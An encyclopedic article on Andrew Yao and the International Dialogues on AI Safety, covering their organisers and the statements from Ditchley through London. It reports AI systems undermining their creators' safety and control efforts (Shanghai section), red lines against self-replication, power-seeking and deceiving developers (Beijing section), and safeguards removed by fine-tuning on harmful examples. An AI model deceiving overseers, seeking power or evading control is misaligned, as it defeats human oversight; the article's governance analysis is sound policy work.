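# Andrew Yao and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

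## Andrew Yao, his fellow conveners and the organisations behind the dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of closed meetings at which scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and Western countries, discuss the most serious risks of artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement about them. The statements do not bind governments or companies. The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four more followed, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was one of the four scientists who convened the first dialogue, and he has signed the statements from all five.

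### Yao's career

Yao made his name in the theory of computation, long before AI safety existed as a field. Born in Shanghai in 1946, he moved with his family to Hong Kong and then to Taiwan, where he went to university. He took a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1972. He says in the Kyoto Prize's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* that he then came across computer science by chance. He finished a second doctorate, in computer science, at the University of Illinois in 1975. He taught at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and from 1986 at Princeton.

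The Association for Computing Machinery gave Yao its Turing Award for 2000, the best-known prize in computing. The work it honoured included communication complexity, a field he started, which is the study of the least interaction that two or more parties need to carry out a computation together. It also included his work on pseudorandom numbers, the random-looking sequences that computers generate by rule and that cryptography relies on. According to Tsinghua University's *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001), the quality of a pseudorandom number generator was a matter of empirical opinion until Yao defined a good one as one whose output no efficient test can tell apart from true randomness.

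He left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. The South China Morning Post's *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad* reports that he had spent almost forty years in the United States and describes him as China's only Turing laureate. He has been dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) since 2011, and is also dean of the university's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names him as a leader of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

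### The other three conveners

Yoshua Bengio, also a Turing laureate, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He leads the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence and drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations for its 2026 edition (Liu and Yuan, 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*).

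Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In February 2026 he spoke for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI at a meeting in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the meeting.

Ya-Qin Zhang was president of Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, before he became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Two of the four conveners are Chinese and two are Western, and both Chinese conveners work at Tsinghua.

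### Conveners, organisers, hosts and signatories

Accounts of the dialogues use several terms for the people and bodies behind them, and the differences affect how much credit Yao can claim. The conveners are the scientists in whose names the dialogues are called. An organiser arranges and facilitates the meeting. Host institutions lend a venue or join as local partners, though the IDAIS website also uses "hosted" for the organiser. Signatories are the people who signed the statement, including some of the organisers' staff, so a signature shows that someone agreed with the statement but doesn't indicate their rank.

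| Dialogue | Organiser | Partner institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | FAR.AI | CHAI; Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI | Beijing Academy of AI |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI | Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Shanghai AI Laboratory |
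| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Conveners' own institutions were partners in two of the dialogues, Russell's CHAI at Ditchley and Yao's Qi Zhi Institute in Shanghai. These partnerships are a more tangible contribution than the title of convener, which is hard to define.

Tsinghua's accounts make the title of convener sound weightier. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the first dialogue as "co-initiated" by the four scientists and calls them founding members. The Chinese word in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) also means initiators. FAR.AI, an American AI safety non-profit, says in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it "organized and facilitated" the meeting and that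 the four scientists convened it. Both descriptions can be true, but they don't establish who first had the idea, who chose the guests or who drafted the statement. The title does show that Yao was willing to put his reputation behind the meeting in public.

### From FAR.AI to the Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum has not run IDAIS from the start, though a reader new to the series today will probably think it has. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, attributes the series to the Forum without mentioning FAR.AI. He also mistakenly places the first meeting at Bletchley Park, probably because the British government held its AI Safety Summit there that same autumn. The Forum's own *Our mission* does little to correct the impression, since it includes Ditchley among "our three convenings so far".

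FAR.AI ran the first meeting, in partnership with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the meeting and, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, later co-founded the Forum. Heide had been studying Chinese AI progress and policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and had earlier worked at several groups that analyse China, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies. McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta and worked as a consultant at Deloitte, according to his FAR.AI profile.

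The Forum began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, an arrangement in which an established charity lends a new venture its legal status and administration. It ran the Beijing and Venice dialogues under this arrangement. The Forum began separating from FAR.AI in the second half of 2024 and had its own charitable status in the United States by 1 May 2025, when FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the separation was complete. The two organisations remain close, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity. Gleave, Heide and McGurk all signed the first three statements.

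Shanghai was thus the first dialogue the Forum ran as an independent body. According to the IDAIS website, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, and besides the dialogues it does research, advises other non-profits and publishes a newsletter, the China AI Bulletin. It is also in contact with Yao between dialogues. In March 2026 Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for talks with him and his colleagues.

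### Track II dialogue and the Pugwash model

Diplomats call official talks between governments track 1. Track 2 talks are between people from rival countries who have no mandate to negotiate for their governments, though they may know officials well and hope to influence them. In track 1.5 talks, officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts. *Saad Siddiqui*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of one of the Forum's researchers, describes IDAIS as a "Track 2 dialogue", and the label fits most participants. But one signatory at Venice was an assistant chief executive of the Singaporean government agency for digital media.

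Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. These connections could limit what Chinese participants feel able to say and change how foreigners interpret what they do say. They make a Chinese scientist's signature harder to read as a purely personal opinion, but could also make it more useful, because ideas from the dialogues may reach the government more directly.

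Unofficial channels mattered more for a time because official talks had stopped. The United States and China held government talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years, until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to resume them, as Xiao (2026) recounts in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*. The Venice, Shanghai and London dialogues all took place during that gap. By November 2026 the governments were working on both a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, which Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* discusses. IDAIS was not the only unofficial forum. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, published in July 2026, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a separate track II dialogue on AI and national security, which therefore predates IDAIS.

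People most often compare IDAIS to the Pugwash Conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn jointly of the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty of them met two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The conferences shared in the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels presents IDAIS as a similar exchange for the age of AI and credits Pugwash with influencing treaties including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. He has ties to the dialogues himself, having co-founded the Berggruen Institute, the Forum's partner for the Venice dialogue. The participants drew a similar parallel in their statement from Beijing, which recalls that scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War but does not name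 Pugwash.

Guest and colleagues also rely on Pugwash, but they discuss its problems more openly. Much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought sympathetic to communism, and the conferences lost credibility in the United States as a result. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attack. Others found Pugwash too anti-communist. Visa problems kept some invited scientists away, and those who came never fully set aside their national loyalties. Chinese scientists took little part, so the Soviet case has to stand in for the Chinese one. The analogy is also limited because governments owned the warheads, whereas companies build most of the leading AI systems, so scientists who want to repeat what Pugwash did have to persuade both governments and companies.

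### What such dialogues can achieve, and how they can go wrong

The report by Guest, Aird and Heide is the closest thing to a design manual for meetings like these. It is dated 31 October 2023, the date the IDAIS website gives for the Ditchley dialogue. It discusses a dialogue about catastrophic risks from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The participants would come from at least the United States and China, and most would be technical experts, with none representing a government. This closely matches IDAIS, though the main text never names it. Heide, whom the title page lists as a scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, was also an organiser of IDAIS. The report therefore shows how people close to the series thought about it, but it offers little evidence of whether the series works, and Guest, Aird and Heide do not claim that it does. They drew their advice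 from past events, from handbooks on track II diplomacy written mainly with violent conflicts in mind, and from their own experience, which they describe as limited for safety dialogues.

Guest and colleagues see two main benefits. A dialogue can make influential people in several countries more concerned and better informed about AI risks, and it can be a step towards deeper cooperation, such as a treaty or an international regulator. They expect most of the effect to come in private, when participants talk to their own institutions back home. A published statement in which experts from both countries say they are worried also gives each side less reason to hold back on safety measures in the belief that the other will not reciprocate.

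The best precedent for a statement with practical consequences is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted recommendations from its summary statement. But Asilomar hardly tested cooperation between rivals. By one count, only 12 of its 139 participants came from institutions outside the United States and its allies, and six of those were from Switzerland.

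The first harm they describe is that discussing how dangerous AI could become also draws attention to how powerful it could become. They report from their own experience that people who hear about extreme risks sometimes respond by wanting their own side to build the technology faster. They recommend that facilitators keep the discussion on safety and spend little time on military uses, which invite competitive thinking.

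A badly run dialogue could also harm the people who attend. Critics at home may accuse them of consorting with an adversary, and officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without authority. Organisers can make clear that all participants speak only for themselves, keep wider disputes between the countries off the agenda, and invite people from third countries so that the event looks less like a bilateral negotiation. The authors acknowledge that inviting people from third countries can leave the Chinese participants feeling outnumbered, because most of the other countries strong in AI research are American allies.

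Finally, researchers might share technical insights that help others build more capable systems. That could speed up development, spread dangerous techniques and make employers reluctant to let their staff attend. The report recommends rules against sharing such details and a focus on conceptual questions. It also downplays the danger, I think rightly, since a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish a paper.

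IDAIS follows much of this advice. The Forum refuses money from AI laboratories, which addresses the worry about tainted funding, and scientists from Singapore and other third countries have signed statements. Guest and colleagues favour neutral ground and suggest Singapore or Switzerland, but two of the five dialogues have taken place in China and two in England. They were also undecided about publishing names. Anonymity makes it easier for people to attend and speak freely, but a statement without well-known names attracts less attention and carries less credibility. IDAIS keeps its discussions private but publishes the names of its signatories, so much of each statement's value comes from the standing of people like Yao.

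## The first dialogue at Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first dialogue ran from 18 to 20 October 2023. More than 20 AI scientists and governance experts came from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and other European countries, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The dialogue was partly a preparation for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government was due to hold at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The summit was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. In their press release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the organisers gave their aims as a shared understanding of the risks, input to talks between governments, and a basis for further cooperation against the worst outcomes. FAR.AI's announcement, *Leading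 Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, includes human extinction among those outcomes.

The signatories published their statement on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, which may be why the IDAIS website gives that date for the dialogue. The press release of the same day dates the meeting to "earlier this month", which fits the Tsinghua dates. Gardels got the place wrong. The Ditchley Foundation, which owns Ditchley Park, records in *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* that it held a dialogue of experts in October, "notably from the US and China", to prepare for the summit at Bletchley. Almost at once, a news report confused the two events, introducing the Chinese signatories as academics attending the Bletchley summit. *The actual statement*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes that report.

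Ditchley was hardly a neutral venue. The foundation dates from 1958, and its founding articles refer to the common benefit of Britons and Americans. Its stated aim is to renew democratic societies and their alliances. In April 2023 it worked with the US National Security Council on a meeting about capital controls on investment in Chinese technology. Chinese scientists still came six months later. Having Yao and Zhang among the conveners may have made it easier for them to attend, though this is a guess.

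### The signatories

Nineteen people signed the statement, including four who worked at institutions in mainland China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng and HongJiang Zhang. Yi Zeng was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and HongJiang Zhang was chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, though Tsinghua AIR describes him as an adviser to the academy. It also lists him as a visiting professor at Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, so three of the four had ties to Tsinghua. The press release does not name the participants who did not sign, so outsiders cannot tell why they didn't or how many of them were Chinese.

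Signing was probably not a great political risk for the four. On 18 October, the day the dialogue began, Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, described the dialogue and the initiative in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. It also reported that Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the Bletchley summit.

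### The claim of existential risk

The statement is about 500 words long and begins with misuse. The signatories wrote that people could easily bypass the safety filters in current models, and that frontier systems produced convincing misinformation and might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control. They thought even aligned systems, which pursue what their designers intend, could destabilise existing institutions or strip them of power. Taking these dangers together, they believed AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or would permanently ruin its prospects.

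The English sentence is cautious. It gives no probability, and it rests on misuse and social disruption as well as loss of control. The signatories cited no evidence, although some existed for the point about filters. AI Safety in China summarised an experiment in which researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, trained openly available models on just 100 harmful examples. After one hour of graphics processor time, the models produced harmful content despite their safeguards and remained useful for ordinary tasks.

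The organisers also published the statement in Chinese, with a stronger version of the sentence, in which AI *will* (将) pose an existential risk to all humanity in the coming decades. The stronger wording could be deliberate or just a loose translation. Tsinghua AIR reprinted the Chinese text in full, with Yao's name under it, so Chinese readers saw a firmer claim than English readers did.

### What the signatories asked for

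The signatories wanted governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain level of capability. Open-source copies and modified versions would count too, which makes sense given how cheaply the researchers in Shanghai and California had removed the safeguards from open models. Registration was meant to show governments what systems exist and where new risks are emerging. But the signatories did not say where the threshold should lie, which tests should measure it or who should run them. Developers also learn what a model can do only after training it, so a rule about *creating* models would need some stand-in for capability, such as the amount of computing used in training. The word "use" is also a problem because, read literally, it could oblige every business that relies on a powerful chatbot to register.

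They also asked governments to monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware in one place, which is harder to hide than software, so monitoring could reveal developers who had failed to register. The statement does not define "large" or "incident". It also does not specify whether governments would only need to know where the data centres are or would inspect what runs on them, which would be far more intrusive.

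Independent auditors would examine each frontier developer's information security and the safety of its models. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments, their policies for managing risk, and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are the most original requirement, because repeated wrong forecasts would show that a company does not understand its own product. The proposal did not specify who would license the auditors, who would pay them or how much they would be allowed to see.

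The most drastic demand was for red lines, limits that no AI system may cross. If a system crossed one, its operator would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Governments would cooperate to create and preserve the ability to do this. The signatories did not list any red lines, but the participants in Beijing did so five months later. The signatories also did not explain how anyone could shut down copies of an open-source model on thousands of private computers, possibly in countries that refuse to take part.

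Before releasing a system, developers would also have to show regulators that it would not cross the red lines. For the most advanced models, they would have to show this during training as well. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the regulator has to show that a system is dangerous. The English text asks developers to satisfy regulators, while the Chinese text adds that they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds much more like a licensing system. Neither version specifies what would count as proof.

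Finally, they called on leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They also called on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion", though it is not clear what the proportion refers to. A company could meet its target without doing any more safety work by relabelling work it already does, such as training models to follow instructions, which makes them both safer and easier to sell.

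The signatories were more modest about international institutions. They wanted an "international coordination process" and a global network of research and governance institutions. The news report quoted on LessWrong misdescribed the coordination process as an international regulatory body.

### The conveners' remarks

The press release quotes each convener. Ya-Qin Zhang called for governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research and engineering. Yao stressed the need to "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI". Bengio wanted developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems, and Russell agreed that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems".

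Bengio and Russell went further here than the statement, which asks for proof during training and before release but not before training starts. Yao did not mention developers. The Westerners pressed companies while the Chinese scientists spoke of cooperation and investment, but this is weak evidence of a split, because the organisers selected these single sentences for a press release, and Yao and Zhang both signed a text that puts the burden of proof on developers. Yao's remark shows that he endorsed international cooperation on safety, but not what he argued for at the meeting.

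### "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress"

A second text from the same month shows more about where Yao stood. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper on extreme risks, had 24 authors, including all four conveners and two other Ditchley signatories, Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield. The remaining authors, who did not sign at Ditchley, included Geoffrey Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two more Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi.

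The two texts overlap heavily. Bengio and colleagues also wanted registration of frontier systems, incident reporting, monitoring of supercomputers and a requirement that companies show their plans keep risk acceptably low. They too asked for one third of research budgets, but for "safety and ethical use", which is broader than safety alone. They chose that figure because they thought spending on safety should be comparable to spending on capabilities.

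The paper is more specific about which systems matter. It calls for the closest scrutiny of the few models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and light treatment of small and predictable ones. It lists capabilities that regulators should test for, such as self-replication, breaking into computer systems and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. It also proposes protection for whistleblowers and legal liability for foreseeable harm, and recommends that governments be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. It does not include the Ditchley demand to shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line.

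*Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024, again with Yao as an author. It addresses the question of proof that the Ditchley signatories had left open. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, because a system that fails a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one. The paper therefore proposes safety cases, which are already common in aviation and medical devices. In a safety case, the developer identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and argues from evidence that the system will stay within set limits, using claims that others could prove false. Governments would set those limits and employ experts to check the argument. External auditors would get on-site access from the start of a model's development, including to its inner workings.

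Yao put his name to much the same programme twice in one month, and again the following year, so he probably did not sign at Ditchley merely out of politeness to his fellow guests. The paper had 24 authors, so it is hard to tell from it which ideas were his.

### What governments have adopted since

The first official response was mild. On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The full text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), encourages developers to be transparent but imposes no duty to register models, submit to audits or shut anything down. The governments also promised to support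 an international network of safety research, which resembles one of the Ditchley requests, but the declaration doesn't mention the dialogue.

Concordia AI pointed out in AI Safety in China that China already required companies to register certain algorithms and undergo security reviews, though these requirements were not designed for frontier safety. The Ditchley demands would have extended them. Concordia AI also expected the standing of the Chinese conveners to make the proposals more attractive in China.

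Several American states have since passed laws that cover parts of the list. New York's law is close to the Ditchley proposal on registration. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must register with the state, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Its threshold for models is based on computing, whereas the Ditchley signatories proposed one based on capability, and it requires companies to register but not every sale or use of a model.

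Illinois has written the demand for audits into law, requiring independent ones every year. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes how California is setting up a register of AI auditors and Virginia is studying how to license them.

Proof of safety before release has fared worse. California's law, in force since January 2026, lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose them, and government bodies can then check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this approach *Trust but Verify*. It is far less strict than Russell's "full stop". John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a serious case for it in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

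Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's governor has said the state could require a "kill switch", but the state has not yet done so. None of the three state laws requires companies to spend a set share of their research budget on safety.

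## The four later dialogues, from Beijing in 2024 to London in 2026

### Beijing, March 2024

The Ditchley signatories had demanded red lines without naming any, and the participants in the second dialogue set out to name them. They met on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing, with the Beijing Academy of AI as local partner. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they discussed safety research and possible forms of regulation on the first day and then agreed on a statement. They wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", roughly the claim made in the English text from Ditchley.

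The statement has five red lines. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quotes much of the wording:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". People may be unable to shut down a system that can spread to other computers, and a system that rewrites itself may stop behaving as it did when its developers tested it.
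- No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". An AI agent might do this by acquiring money, computing power or passwords that its task does not require.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
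- No system should be able to deceive its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

The rule against deception protects the other four rules. Developers learn whether a system is close to a red line mainly by testing it, and the tests are of little use if the system can hide its abilities.

Most of the lines concern a system's capabilities, but the one about power concerns its behaviour. Developers can look for a dangerous skill before they release a model, but a system might start to gather power only after release, once it has the opportunity. The words "unduly" and "substantially" also leave a lot to judgement. For example, a chemistry textbook already gives a would-be weapon maker some help, so regulators would have to decide how much more help from an AI system is too much.

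Toby Ord, an Oxford University philosopher who took part and signed, said he had found "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines, Silicon UK reports. The participants had chosen to attend a meeting about extreme risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. But they agreed on specific prohibitions, which is harder than agreeing that AI is dangerous.

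On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, and also discussed existential risk. FAR.AI reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but does not name them, and officials can easily express enthusiasm to famous visitors without committing to anything. Still, the proposal reached people in government within a day, through the kind of private contact that Guest and colleagues expected to matter most.

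Yao signed, and the organisers listed him with Bengio and Hinton as the Turing laureates who had called for red lines. Their announcement quotes Bengio but not Yao.

### Venice, September 2024

The third dialogue, held at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice, was about how to enforce the red lines. The organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) gives the dates as 6 to 8 September 2024, but the IDAIS website lists the start as 5 September. The conveners were the same four as at Ditchley. The sessions covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, according to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

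The signatories described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, whoever pays for it. They therefore asked states to cooperate on safety and keep it separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities. Keeping the two separate would be hard, because methods that make a model more reliable often make it more useful too.

The full text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), has three proposals. The one most directly tied to the red lines is a "safety assurance framework", under which developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross lines such as those from Beijing. Governments would set early-warning thresholds short of each line. For the line on weapons, a threshold might be a model's ability to correct a novice's laboratory mistakes. Models below the thresholds would need only limited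 testing. The developer of a model above one would have to submit a safety case before deployment, and the state could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release.

Auditors would get enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. Checks would continue after release, because AI systems may interact with each other and with users in ways no one can predict from testing them alone. For instance, a model could shut down automatically if used in conditions its safety case did not cover.

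The signatories set a very high standard for the safety case: a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe, as in other safety-critical branches of engineering. An engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, but there is no comparable theory for large neural networks, and the signatories conceded that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. A government that applied the standard literally would probably have to stop every model above the thresholds. Some signatories may have wanted that outcome, but they did not say so explicitly in the text.

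The emergency preparedness agreements were for cases in which prevention fails or dangerous systems arrive sooner than expected. Each state would give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would then write a joint contingency plan, and an international body would bring them together and make sure every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires. The signatories did not define tripwires, which are presumably warning signs that trigger an agreed response. States could enforce the rules by making access to their markets depend on compliance.

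This was far more ambitious than the "international coordination process" in the Ditchley statement. In the longer term, the signatories also wanted an international regime that would stop anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

Such rules work only if states can tell whether others are keeping them. American and Chinese officials have little reason to trust test results from each other's developers, and neither country will let the other's inspectors examine its best models freely. The signatories therefore called for research on verification methods that preserve secrecy, including independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. At first these methods would let a state confirm a developer's test results and safeguards. Later they might also let states check each other's compliance, including their declarations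 of large training runs. New global funds would pay for the work and grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

On the second day, a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the scientists to hear the proposals. Yao signed the statement, but the organisers' announcement again quotes someone else, this time Zhang.

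### Shanghai, July 2025

Yao's contribution is clearest at the fourth dialogue, held from 22 to 25 July 2025. His Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute was a partner, along with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and his name appears next to Hinton's in the headline on the IDAIS website. The organisers did not say what the institute provided, which could have been money, staff, invitations or just its name. As dean, Yao must at least have accepted the partnership.

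The subject was deception by AI systems and the possibility that they could escape human control. The signatories stated that some systems already show the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' efforts to keep them safe and under control. "Propensity" makes this a stronger claim than one about capability alone, because it means that the systems sometimes do undermine those efforts. The statement supports the claim with examples and case studies. Such evidence is less worrying if the tendency appears only in tests designed to provoke it than if it appears in ordinary use.

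Sixteen months earlier, the participants in Beijing had treated deception as something to prohibit in advance. The Shanghai finding does not prove that any system had crossed the Beijing red line on deception, which covers only deceit about the other red lines. But it made the Venice plan harder to carry out, because a safety case that relies on a model's behaviour in tests is weaker if the model may be undermining them.

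The signatories made three recommendations. The most immediate was that governments should require developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, have people attack them to find flaws (red-teaming), and monitor them before and after release. They also wanted the international community to agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The word "verifiable" combines the work of the Beijing and Venice dialogues, and would rule out vague terms that outsiders could not check, such as "unduly". Finally, they called for research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards to a finished model.

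Afterwards, as in Beijing, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies.

### London, April 2026

The participants met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. They shifted their focus from AI systems that escape control to people who use AI to attack others, particularly non-state actors such as criminals, terrorist groups and individuals. The subject suited a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists because governments on both sides fear such people and can discuss the threat without accusing each other. The signatories asked all states to recognise the common threat and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

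Tsinghua AIR published the statement in both languages on 27 May. The signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They also wrote that, in two years, such systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at designing and troubleshooting laboratory experiments in biology. The statement doesn't mention red lines, but by this description some systems had approached, or perhaps crossed, the Beijing red lines on cyberattacks and weapons.

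The main measure against cyberattacks was testing before deployment. Governments and developers would jointly set capability thresholds. A model that reached one would have to be tested, and its wider release might be delayed to give defenders time to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot take them back. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to establish these rules rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone, but they did not specify whether this meant national laws or a treaty.

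Alongside the delays, developers would control access by giving trusted defenders a model early, then checking the identity of later users and watching for misuse. The signatories also wanted governments to share information about threats, protect critical infrastructure and pay for more secure software. They described these measures as necessary but not sufficient.

Identity checks are useless for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, so the signatories recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from these models' training data. They expected this to slow the spread of the capability but not to stop it. They also called for comprehensive, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules. A pathogen designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, and companies that produce DNA to order could refuse dangerous requests.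 But screening that compares orders with known pathogens might miss new designs, which the signatories expected AI to help produce.

The English and official Chinese versions differ again. In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but in Chinese the figures are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese footnote also defines non-state actors as those who act without a government's authorisation, so it more clearly excludes private hackers who work for a state. The first difference looks like a mistake, but the second could matter if anyone turned the text into an agreement.

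Yao signed, and a photograph in Tsinghua University's account shows him in the front row with the other three conveners. Neither Tsinghua account quotes him.

### The one-year forecast

The London signatories also predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, and wrote that some damage was now likely. The forecast runs until spring 2027 and is specific enough to check at least roughly, though the word "certain" makes it somewhat vague. British officials published several relevant assessments in autumn 2026.

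In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but by late September no one had observed a comparable rise in attacks, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Horne's reason was that attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale, not that AI had invented new kinds of attack.

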